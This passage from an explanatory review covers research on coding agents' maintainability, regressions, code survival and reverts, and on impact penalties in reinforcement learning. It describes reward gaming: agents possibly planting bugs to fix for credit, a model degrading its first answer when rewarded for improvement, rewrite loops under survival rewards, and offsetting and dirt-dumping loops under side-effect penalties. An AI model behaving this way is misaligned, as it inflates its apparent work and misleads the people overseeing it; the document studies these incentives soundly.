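Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents tended to fix fewer bugs when starting from agent-written code than from human code, even when the agent-written code passed its tests. They emptied the functions that a known bug fix would later change and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that restored the old behaviour without already fixing the bug. Another run of the agent then tried to fix the bug, starting from either the rewritten code or the original human code. Across four models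 and four benchmarks, the success rate was lower with agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

Both results can be right. Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite exactly the functions that the next task needed, so any oddity in the code was likely to matter. Pan and colleagues used newer models and smaller, more scattered changes. The best predictors of failure in Patel and colleagues' study were differences in how code checked its inputs and handled errors, which existing tests can miss. A passing test suite therefore shows that agent code is safe to build on only for the behavior the tests cover.

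Neither study found that standard measures of complexity explain when agent code causes trouble. The erosion in SlopCodeBench may still make code harder for people to read, but whether it hinders later agents remains unproven.

### Predicting what an edit will break

An agent could avoid more damage if it knew in advance what its changes might break. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict this while improving its own harness (the prompts, tools and other software that connect a model to its work). The model revised the harness over ten rounds, using 89 command-line tasks. With each set of edits, it listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break.

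Precision here is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes the model predicted. The table compares both with random guessing.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The model predicted about half of its fixes but only one in nine of the tasks it broke. Lin and colleagues call this "regression blindness". But much of the difference comes from the number of candidates. At any time, about 24 of the 89 tasks were failing and could be fixed, while about 65 were passing and could break. Random guesses would have had a precision of about 24% for fixes if drawn from the failing tasks, and 8% for breakages if drawn from the passing ones. The model's precision was about one and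 a half times as high as chance for both. Its warnings were still of little practical use because they missed most of the breakages.

The chance figures also show how much work the edits undid. A random guess is right as often as the event happens, so in an average round about 6.5% of tasks went from failing to passing and 5.6% went from passing to failing. Over the nine rounds with predictions, that makes roughly 52 fixes and 45 breakages, a net gain of seven tasks. This fits the best harness's improvement from 69.7% to 77.0% of tasks solved. Some of the changes in both directions were probably chance variation between runs, which no model could have predicted.

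Harnesses that developers maintain show a similar gap between activity and results. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model on 50 tasks. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but showed no significant improvement in tasks solved. Releases with a high share of bug fixes also used more tokens without solving more tasks. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a small improvement, and a fix to security or the display would not raise the number of tasks solved.

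### Telling the agent which tests to run

Running every test after every edit would catch regressions that the tests cover, but it can take too long in a large project. Running only the tests next to the edited file misses indirect effects. Alonso and colleagues' tool, TDAD, analyses a project in advance and writes a text file listing the tests that depend on each source file. The agent looks up the files it has changed, runs the listed tests and repairs what it broke before submitting.

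On the same 100 tasks, the tool reduced regressions from 562 to 155, or from 6.08% to 1.82% of the pass-to-pass tests that the researchers ran. The number of tasks solved fell from 31 to 29. Telling the agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests to check, raised the regression rate to 9.94%.

Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 regressions avoided. On one, the number of broken tests fell from 322 to 12. On the other, the agent broke all 80 tests without the tool and submitted no patch with it. The number of patches that broke at least one test hardly changed, from 26 of 86 to 25 of 74. The tool may prevent the rare patches that break many tests, but this experiment gives little evidence that it prevents ordinary regressions.

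Alonso and colleagues propose a net score for future benchmarks:

net score = share of tasks solved − α × regression rate

with α above 1, because breaking something usually costs more than failing to fix something. The result depends on how one counts regressions. With α at 1.5 and the share of broken tests as the rate, the tool raises the score from 21.9 to 26.3. If the rate is instead the share of tasks on which the agent broke anything, the score slips from −8 to −8.5.

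A second trial used a different model and 25 tasks. The model solved 6 tasks without the tool and 8 with it, with no regressions in either case. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

### Has an agent planted a bug to fix it?

A coding agent could introduce a bug, fix it and get credit for the fix, like the programmer in the *Dilbert* cartoon. The research literature appears to contain no documented case of an agent doing this on its own initiative, though news reports or companies' incident records might.

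The failures in these benchmarks look accidental rather than strategic. An agent that broke things to earn credit for repairs would have to go back and repair them, but the agents in FeatureArc almost never noticed their earlier errors. The benchmarks also don't reward planting bugs, so they can't show what an agent would do if it were rewarded for each repair.

Researchers deliberately plant bugs to create training tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one patch inserts a bug and another weakens the existing tests so that they no longer reveal it. A solver agent then tries to repair the program and earns a reward if all the original tests pass. Its failed attempts become new bugs for it to solve. The solver therefore creates some of its own work, but it gains nothing by failing on purpose as long as training rewards each attempt only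 for its own result.

The closest evidence of an agent responding to such an incentive still comes from Cho and colleagues, who rewarded a small programming model only for improving on its first answer. This often made the first answer worse. A coding agent would face the same incentive if its reward counted every test that went from failing to passing in its own latest code, without subtracting the tests it had broken.

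## Reverts, churn and how long agents' work lasts

Benchmarks evaluate a change when the agent submits it, using prewritten tests. In a real project, colleagues keep working with the code for months and may rewrite or delete it. Recording when a later commit changes or deletes each added line turns a gross count of lines written into a kind of net measure. An agent that adds a line on Monday and removes it on Tuesday then gets credit for one day. This measure can reveal regressions, which tests also catch, and faults that no test covers, such as a misunderstanding of what users wanted.

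Churn is the share of code that programmers change or delete soon after writing it. GitClear, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, popularized the term with *Coding on Copilot* (2024). The company examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that two-week churn was rising as AI assistants spread, as Rahman, Begoug and Shihab recount in *Will It Survive?* (2026).

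GitClear benefits when companies worry about churn, but its method is a larger problem. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that the company could not tell which lines came from an AI, so it compared code from before and after the release of GitHub's assistant Copilot. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) object in *Agentic Much?* that anything else that changed in those years could also have raised churn. They also cite Tao Xiao and colleagues, who looked for explicit traces of ChatGPT and Copilot in software projects and found no significant change in churn after adoption.

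Coding agents allow a better comparison because their work can often be identified by the account that opens a pull request or by a line in the commit message.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Researchers who study how long code lasts borrow their statistics from medical trials, in which some patients are still alive when the trial ends. Similarly, some lines are still unchanged when observation stops, and all anyone knows is that they lasted at least that long. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of lines that survive to time *t* allows for this:

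S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each moment up to *t* when any line changes. In each bracket, *d* is the number of lines that change at that moment, and *n* is the number still unchanged and under observation just before it.

Suppose an agent adds ten lines on various dates, counting each line's age from its merge. Two lines change when they are 10 days old. Four others were merged late, so observation ends when they are 20 days old. One of the remaining four changes at 30 days. The estimated survival past 30 days is 8/10 × 3/4 = 0.6. Dividing the seven unchanged lines by ten would give 0.7, which is too high because it counts four lines as surviving 30 days when they were observed for only 20.

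A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups of lines change. If 10 in every 1,000 human lines not yet changed are changed on a given day, and 8 in every 1,000 such agent lines are, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the agent's code tends to last longer. If the ratio stays the same over time, the share of agent lines that survive is the share of human lines that survive raised to the power of the ratio. When 70% of human lines last a year, a ratio of 0.8 implies that 0.7⁰·⁸, or 75%, of agent lines do, and a ratio of 1.5 implies 59%.

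### One dataset, 88 analyses

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source projects. They followed each line for at least five months, up to the end of 2025, and compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project. They separated Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous software engineer, from four agents that work under closer human supervision (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

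The supervised agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 0.76 relative to human lines, so they lasted longer. Devin's ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference. Within GitClear's two-week window, later commits changed 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of the human lines. For all agents together, the ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days, so a study with a short window would have missed most of the difference.

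These results give every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the human lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. When they weighted every line equally in the real data, none of the differences was statistically significant.

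In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) then tested how far such choices determine the answer. They started from all 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests had added to the same projects, including lines in copied and machine-generated files. They calculated 88 hazard ratios, each from a different combination of defensible choices, which they call a specification. Half of the specifications, 22 for each group of agents, compare code across all projects. The table shows how their results depend on whether the analysis treats lines as independent evidence.

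| Agents | Treatment of lines | Agent code lasts longer | No clear difference | Agent code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Independent | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervised | Grouped by pull request | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised | Grouped by repository | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Devin | Independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Devin | Grouped by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Devin | Grouped by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

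Grouping lines by repository is the most defensible option because lines in the same project tend to change together. For example, one commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check. That was one decision by one team, but treating lines as independent counts it as 128 pieces of evidence. With each line counted once, Devin's code across projects changed at 0.90 times the human rate. The 95% confidence interval is 0.88 to 0.91 if lines are treated as independent, which looks conclusive, but 0.43 to 1.89 if they are grouped by repository. The wider interval is consistent with Devin's code changing at less than half the human rate or at nearly twice that rate.

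Rahman and colleagues shuffled the agent and human labels 500 times and repeated the analyses to see what chance alone would produce. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave as many "lasts longer" results as the supervised agents had. Devin had three "changes sooner" results, but 35% of the shuffles gave at least that many, so they are weak evidence that its code is short-lived.

The other 44 specifications compare code only within projects. The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 11 of their 22 specifications and changed sooner in one. Most of this advantage comes from Copilot, the only one of the four agents with a clear difference of its own in the main within-project comparison. None of Devin's 22 specifications showed a difference, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code. With so few projects, the comparison could reliably detect a difference only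 if Devin's lines changed at less than about a third of the human rate or more than three times that rate, so it cannot show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

### Why the choices matter

Devin's hazard ratio across projects was 0.90 when lines were weighted equally, 1.19 when pull requests were weighted equally, and 1.56 when blocks of adjacent lines were weighted equally. One pull request explains most of this variation. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the main analysis, and later commits changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. Leaving it out raises the line-level ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Weighting by line is useful to an owner who wants to know how much of the agent's text is still in use, and weighting by pull request to one who wants to know how a typical contribution fares.

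The results also depend on how a tool tracks lines. If a programmer inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down, and a tool that checks the old line numbers reports changes that never happened. Rahman and colleagues checked about 300 lines by hand and found that only 36% of the changes such a tool reported were real, compared with 99% for a tool that follows each line through moves and renamed files.

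Projects also store third-party libraries and generated files, which they replace in bulk. Including these files raised the share of human lines that changed during the study from 25.0% to 46.5%. Nearly all the lines in these files came from human pull requests, and most were in one file. Including them also lowered the hazard ratios of both groups of agents from about 0.9 to below 0.4, which made the agents' code look far more durable than human code.

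### Bug fixes and short windows

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear difference overall in how long agents' and humans' code lasted, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 for agents' code (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). At the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unchanged, but the agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. The hazard ratio accounts for this difference in age and compares lines within the same project.

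For corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. This difference is more worrying than one in total changes, because a bug fix suggests that something was wrong. The evidence is still imperfect, since a bug-fixing commit can also change correct lines nearby.

The result also depends on correctly identifying bug fixes. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types and words in commit messages, and had a language model decide the unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the corrective ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, neither clearly different from 1. Keyword rules can misclassify commits. They classed the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines as a bug fix because its title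 contains the word "fix" twice, while two of three language models classed it as an improvement to working code. In an earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, a rule that searched for "auth" to find security work also matched "Co-authored-by", the label with which agents sign commits. This raised the apparent share of testing and security changes to agent code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

Xia and Miller's labels may be more accurate than these examples suggest, because they agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's labels on 100 commits. Their finding is reasonable evidence about the 182 projects they studied, but the other dataset does not confirm it. Xia and Miller also found that agents' code changed sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The hazard ratio rose by about 6% for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed pull requests.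 How long agents' code lasts may therefore depend both on how a team checks it and on its quality.

Popescu and colleagues (2026) found that human code lasts longer than code from any of five agents, though the differences were small. According to Rahman and colleagues, the study took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether all its added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Large commits are less likely to pass this test. If each line had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 20-line commit would survive intact 82% of the time and a 100-line commit only 37% of the time. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with coding agents are larger than purely human ones, so agents could do worse on this test even if their individual lines lasted just as long.

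Rahman and colleagues also ran an approximate version of this test on individual lines in their own data. After three weeks, lines by Claude Code and Devin had survived less often than human lines, while lines by Codex and Copilot had survived more often. When they compared code only within the same project, Copilot's lines were the only ones that differed from human lines, and they lasted longer.

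### What survival leaves out

Deleting code can improve a program, as it did when Bill Atkinson shortened QuickDraw, but a survival measure counts every deleted line as a loss. Code can also survive because nobody uses it, has found its bugs, or understands it well enough to risk a change. A prototype that the team deletes within days may still have been useful if it showed them which design to build.

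Survival also depends on where the code is. Lines in test files tend to last longer, and 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines were in test files, compared with 24.1% of human lines. Rahman and colleagues found that adjusting for this and for each file's history reduced the agents' advantage but did not remove it. Results vary widely between projects. In wandb/weave, later commits changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of human lines, while in lyqht/mini-qr they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of human lines.

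Some code is short-lived because its author is working in stages. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 such commits and found that 14 continued the original task or started the next in a series of similar tasks. A survival measure counts these changes as losses even when they were planned.

The studies disagree about how often agents rewrite agents' work. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 88% of the commits that changed agent code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agents' lines. Counting lines instead of commits does not explain the gap, because agents' share of changed lines was below 10% for both groups in Rahman and colleagues' data. The gap may exist because Xia and Miller's data run until May 2026, and agents may have been doing more of the maintenance by then.

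Nobody in these studies rewarded agents for how long their code survived, and doing so could encourage a new cycle of needless rewrites. If a line earned a point after lasting 14 days, an agent could rewrite it on day 15 and repeat this about 24 times a year without improving the program. Rewarding each day that a line exists would remove the gain from rewriting but, like other counts of lines, would favor long programs. Survival is safer as a way to choose which changes to investigate than as a reward.

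### What a revert means

A revert restores an earlier version, so it looks like clearer evidence of wasted work than an ordinary edit. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and reported that teams reverted 6.1% of those by Codex, 14.5% by Devin and 11.5% by people. Revert rates for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor did not clearly differ from the rate for people.

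For each pull request, Kraishan took the file with the most changes and looked for later commits to that file that were labelled as reverts in their commit messages. This misses cases where a colleague rewrites the code without labelling the change as a revert. As Kraishan describes the method, it could also count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file, which would make agents that work on frequently changed files look worse.

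Kraishan also measured churn as the number of later commits to that file per 100 lines in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's median pull request was almost ten times as long (495 lines, compared with 52 for people), so most of this difference probably comes from dividing by length. None of the five agents clearly had more churn than people on this measure.

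Wikipedia's bots, which make routine edits such as correcting spelling or adding links, are an earlier example of software agents undoing each other's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. The paper concluded that bots designed to help could keep pointlessly reverting each other for years.

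Part of the difference arises because bots make far more edits than people. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed it had ended by the time they wrote, because Wikipedia had moved those links to a central database, Wikidata.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study and looked at why the bots had made the edits. They found that the great majority of the supposed conflicts were routine work, and some were cooperation. In their main example, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days in March 2013, removing links from pages because Wikidata now supplied them. Its operator had proposed the task publicly, and Wikipedia's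 Bot Approvals Group had approved it. The episode falls after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, but their method would have counted it as conflict. The earlier bots' work had not been wasted, since readers had used the links for years.

Geiger and Halfaker point out that repeated reverts in both directions may indicate a conflict, but a single revert does not. Tsvetkova and colleagues examined the order of reverts and found that pairs of bots, typically reverting each other about a month apart, took turns more evenly than pairs of people. That looks more like a loop, but two bots could also alternate because the correct link kept changing. Geiger and Halfaker therefore used edit summaries to work out what each revert was for.

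The same approach would suit coding agents. If a file goes from version A to B and back to A, one change has been undone. If it then returns to B and to A again, somebody should check whether agents are working against each other or repeating work for credit. The commit message or related discussion may explain why. A team can revert a sound change because a launch date moved or another program was not ready for it. A manager should count a revert against the agent only if the agent's change was faulty, and should also look for faulty changes that colleagues replaced without labeling the replacement a revert.

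## Penalties on side effects, and the undoing they can cause

Version control can restore an earlier version of a computer file, but nothing similar can restore a vase that a robot has broken. Researchers in reinforcement learning have therefore looked for a way to discourage damage without listing every object an agent could harm. Their best-known proposal is an impact penalty, a deduction from the agent's reward for changing its surroundings. Such a penalty often does little to stop an agent from dumping dirt on a floor to make more work for itself, even though the dumping changes the surroundings. One form of the penalty also gives an agent a new reason to undo a job it has finished.

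Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward for each step as

*r* − β × *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *s* is the situation after the agent's action, *b* is the baseline, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a ban, a penalty allows damage that the job requires. An agent making an omelette can break eggs because the reward outweighs the penalty. If an agent crossing a room broke a vase to take a shorter path, the penalty would outweigh the gain.

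### Three baselines

Suppose a square of floor is clean in the morning, dust covers it at ten, and a machine cleans it at eleven. The baseline determines whether the machine is penalized, and for how long.

- The starting state is the room as the agent found it. The square deviates from ten until eleven, while it is dusty.
- Inaction since the start is the room as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The square would still be dusty, so it deviates from eleven onward, for as long as it stays clean.
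- Inaction for one step is the room as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The square deviates once, at eleven.

Using the starting state as the baseline means an agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, but under some penalties with this baseline it takes the sushi off the belt first, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. They call this interference. The other two baselines avoid it, since the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

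### Measuring lost options

The simplest measure of deviation is a distance, such as the number of squares that differ from the baseline. It treats improvement and damage alike. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post, quotes Krakovna's objection that a symmetric distance penalizes an agent as heavily for saving a vase as for breaking it.

Another simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This distinguishes a broken vase from a moved one, but it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase then receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. In an account of the research, the Future of Life Institute gives the example of an agent making an omelette, which incurs the full penalty when it breaks the first egg.

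Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many options an action has closed off. Let *n* be the number of steps the agent needs to get from situation *s* to situation *x*, and define

reach(*s*, *x*) = γⁿ

with a value of zero if the agent can't get there at all. The deviation is then

*d*(*s*, *b*) = average over all *x* of max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

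Each situation that becomes harder to reach adds to the penalty, and situations that become easier to reach don't reduce it. Breaking two vases is therefore penalized more than breaking one. With γ = 1, the penalty counts only situations that the agent can no longer reach, while with γ below 1 it also counts those that now take longer to reach.

Attainable utility preservation replaces situations with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one and deduct

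λ × Σ|Q(*a*) − Q(nothing)| / ΣQ(nothing)

Each sum runs over the auxiliary goals. Q(*a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect toward a goal after taking action *a* now, and Q(nothing) is the same quantity if it does nothing for one step. The weight λ has the same role as β. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty on a similar scale however large the goals' rewards are.

The auxiliary goals don't have to describe anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated 30 of them at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They reason that spilled paint or a broken machine interferes with so many goals that a random sample will include some of them. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes more able to pursue its goals, and a penalty on losses alone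 would not count that gain.

### Dumping dirt under a penalty

This example uses the same floor of ten squares, four of them dirty, with 100 steps, no dust, and 1 point for each square cleaned. One machine cleans the four dirty squares and stops. Another repeatedly cleans and dirties one of them all day. The table shows how large β must be for each machine to earn no more than it would by standing idle.

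| Baseline | Measure of deviation | Cleans four squares and stops | Cleans and dirties one square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Number of squares that differ | 0.010 | 1 |
| One step | Number of squares that differ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | 5.6 | 209 |
| One step | Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | 209 | 105 |
| Either | Relative reachability, γ = 1 | No β is enough | No β is enough |

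Without dust, measuring deviations from inaction since the start gives the same results as measuring them from the starting state. Under both baselines, the honest machine is penalized on every later step for the squares it has cleaned. These deviations add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 96 × 4 = 394, so it earns 4 − 394β. The looping machine restores the original floor on every second step and earns 50 − 50β. Stopping the loop therefore takes a β of about 1, while a β of just over 0.01 is enough to stop honest cleaning. The honest machine could reduce its penalty by waiting until the last four steps to clean.

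The one-step baseline does better. Cleaning a square and dirtying one each incur a penalty of β, so a single cleaning earns 1 − β and a full round of the loop earns 1 − 2β. If β is at least 0.5 but less than 1, cleaning is worthwhile and the loop is unprofitable. As with the earlier charge for electricity, the owner has to choose β to suit the price paid for cleaning.

Relative reachability needs a far larger β, because a mess the machine can clean up barely reduces its ability to reach other states. The ten squares have 1,024 possible arrangements of clean and dirty, and the machine can get from any of them to any other. Dirtying a square puts half of these arrangements one step further away. With γ = 0.99, the average loss of reachability is about 0.0048, so it takes a β of about 105 to stop a round of dumping and cleaning from yielding a net gain. With γ = 1, the loss is zero, and the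 loop yields a net gain under any β.

This is a reasonable result for a measure meant to prevent irreversible harm. If the room also contains a vase, breaking it makes half of all arrangements permanently unreachable, and the penalty is 100 times as large as for dirtying a square. With β at 10 and the starting-state baseline, the machine loses nearly 5 points for each step on which the vase is broken. The penalty for a full round of the loop is less than a tenth of a point under either baseline. An owner who tunes the penalty to protect vases would probably still let the machine gain points from the loop.

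Attainable utility preservation has the same weakness. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step on which a certain square is clean. With γ at 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, a clean square yields 250 points over an endless run. Dirtying it delays the reward by a step, which lowers the total by about 1 point, and cleaning it changes the total by about as much. Together these changes are about 2/250 of the total, so the penalty for each round is 0.008λ, and λ would have to be at least 125 to stop a loop that earns 1 point per round. Turner and colleagues' default was 0.67, which gives a penalty of about 0.005 points per round.

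They couldn't have raised λ very far in their own tests. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal and so incurred a penalty of λ. With λ above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward, and the agent never reached the goal.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

A penalty can also cause undoing that a gross count would not. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt during a 20-step episode. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent may show the offsetting introduced earlier by taking the vase off, collecting the points, and putting it back on the belt to break.

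Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step on which its surroundings deviate from the baseline, and 15 steps remain. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a safe vase is a deviation. The agent would lose 30 of its 50 points by leaving the vase safe. Putting it back avoids most of that penalty, and the agent keeps the 50 points because the reward was for taking the vase off, not for keeping it safe.

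The one-step baseline removes this incentive by penalizing each change only when the agent makes it. The agent loses 2 points once for saving the vase and is left with 48. On the next step, putting the vase back would change what happens to it and bring another 2-point penalty, while doing nothing would bring no penalty, so the agent does best by leaving the vase alone.

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each measure and added a third world, where the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. The table lists the undesirable behaviour each combination produced.

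| Measure of deviation | Starting state | Inaction since the start | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline | Traps the box | Traps the box; puts the vase back if γ is below 1 | Traps the box |
| Relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back, except with γ = 1 and only losses counted | None |
| Attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back, though one version sometimes did not | None |

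An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in the vase world, so the penalty caused the problem there. In the box world, the unpenalized agent scored 0, and penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility raised the score close to 1 with every baseline.

The exception in the middle column is the agent that counts only losses, with γ = 1. It incurs no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because it could still put it back, so it has no penalty to escape by offsetting. Because reversible changes carry no penalty, the agent can also dump and clean in a loop without being penalized.

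Turner and colleagues isolated the effect of the baseline more cleanly. Their agent with the one-step baseline behaved well in all five small worlds. When they changed only the baseline, to inaction since the start, the agent failed in the world with the conveyor belt but still passed the other four. They conclude that the baseline caused the failure, and the comparison supports that conclusion.

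These experiments are several years old and mainly of historical interest. The worlds were a few squares across, and the agents learned a separate value for every situation. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the β that gave the best result on a hidden performance score that the owner of a real robot would not have. The results show what each rule encourages under favourable conditions, but not how often a capable agent would behave this way in other settings.

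### Harm the agent no longer has reason to repair

A penalty that looks only one step ahead can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent acted on that step. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. Comparing a rollout after the drop with one in which the agent had held on reveals the broken vase, so the penalty applies when the agent lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at all later moments, giving less weight to distant ones. Both methods require a model that can predict the future.

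Even with rollouts, an agent may not prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase is 10 points and the agent loses 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. With the one-step baseline, the agent loses 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the broken vase. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break unless the agent acts. Closing the door would lose the agent 1 more point and would not return the 10, so it leaves the door open.

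If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door is even less attractive, because saving the vase then counts as another change from the default. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the vase stays safe at home in that baseline. The agent then loses 1 point by closing the door and 10 by leaving it open, so it closes the door.

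*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under the name Vika, gives a higher-stakes example. An agent driving a car accelerates toward its destination. If it then does nothing, the car will keep moving at a constant speed, run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is part of the baseline of doing nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

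Similarly, the one-step baseline penalizes a cleaning robot once for spilling soil from a plant pot and doesn't reduce the penalty if the robot sweeps it up. If the owner also stops rewarding the robot for cleaned squares, to discourage deliberate spills, it may leave the soil where it is.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes, so an agent judged against that crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a related fault in rollouts. A robot that jumps may have a good plan for landing, but a rollout that simulates it doing nothing after it leaves the ground predicts a fall.

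### When undoing is the right thing to do

Turner and colleagues treat offsetting as a fault to remove, giving the example of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that this view is right about the vase on the belt but wrong about the door. The agent should not undo its rescue of the vase, because saving the vase is the purpose of the first task. It should close the door once it is outside, because opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. The one-step baseline prevents both kinds of undoing, while a baseline of inaction since the start encourages both.

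The paper's own method uses inaction since the start. It treats side effects as damage to jobs that the agent might have to do later in the same place. Besides its current reward, the agent receives a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some randomly chosen situation. Left at that, the agent would take sushi from customers to keep tasks involving sushi possible. The method therefore imagines a second agent that has done nothing so far and then attempts the same future task. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the imagined one needs *m*, the reward for that task is

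γ^max(*n*, *m*)

The slower of the two determines the reward, so the agent gains nothing by preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Agents using the exact version of the method caused no side effects and did not interfere with the sushi in any world where the calculation was feasible. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. The exact version ran out of memory in the largest world, a puzzle with three boxes. In that world, an agent that used a neural network to approximate the future-task reward left an average of 1.04 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 3 for an agent without that reward.

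This method wouldn't stop the dumping machine either. It multiplies the future-task reward by 1 − γ on every step except the last, so with γ at 0.99 it penalizes a brief mess even less than relative reachability does. Even at β = 1,000, the largest value in the experiments, a round of dumping and cleaning on the ten-square floor would lose the machine about 0.05 points and earn it 1.

To prevent the unwanted kind of offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues propose changing the task reward. Instead of 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, the agent would earn 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact. If it put the vase back, it would miss out on 1 point for each step after the vase broke, so it leaves the vase safe as long as the penalty for doing so is below 1 point per step. An open door earns nothing, so the agent still closes it. Rewarding the state in this way also removes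 the gain from dumping dirt, so it would handle both problems for the cleaner.

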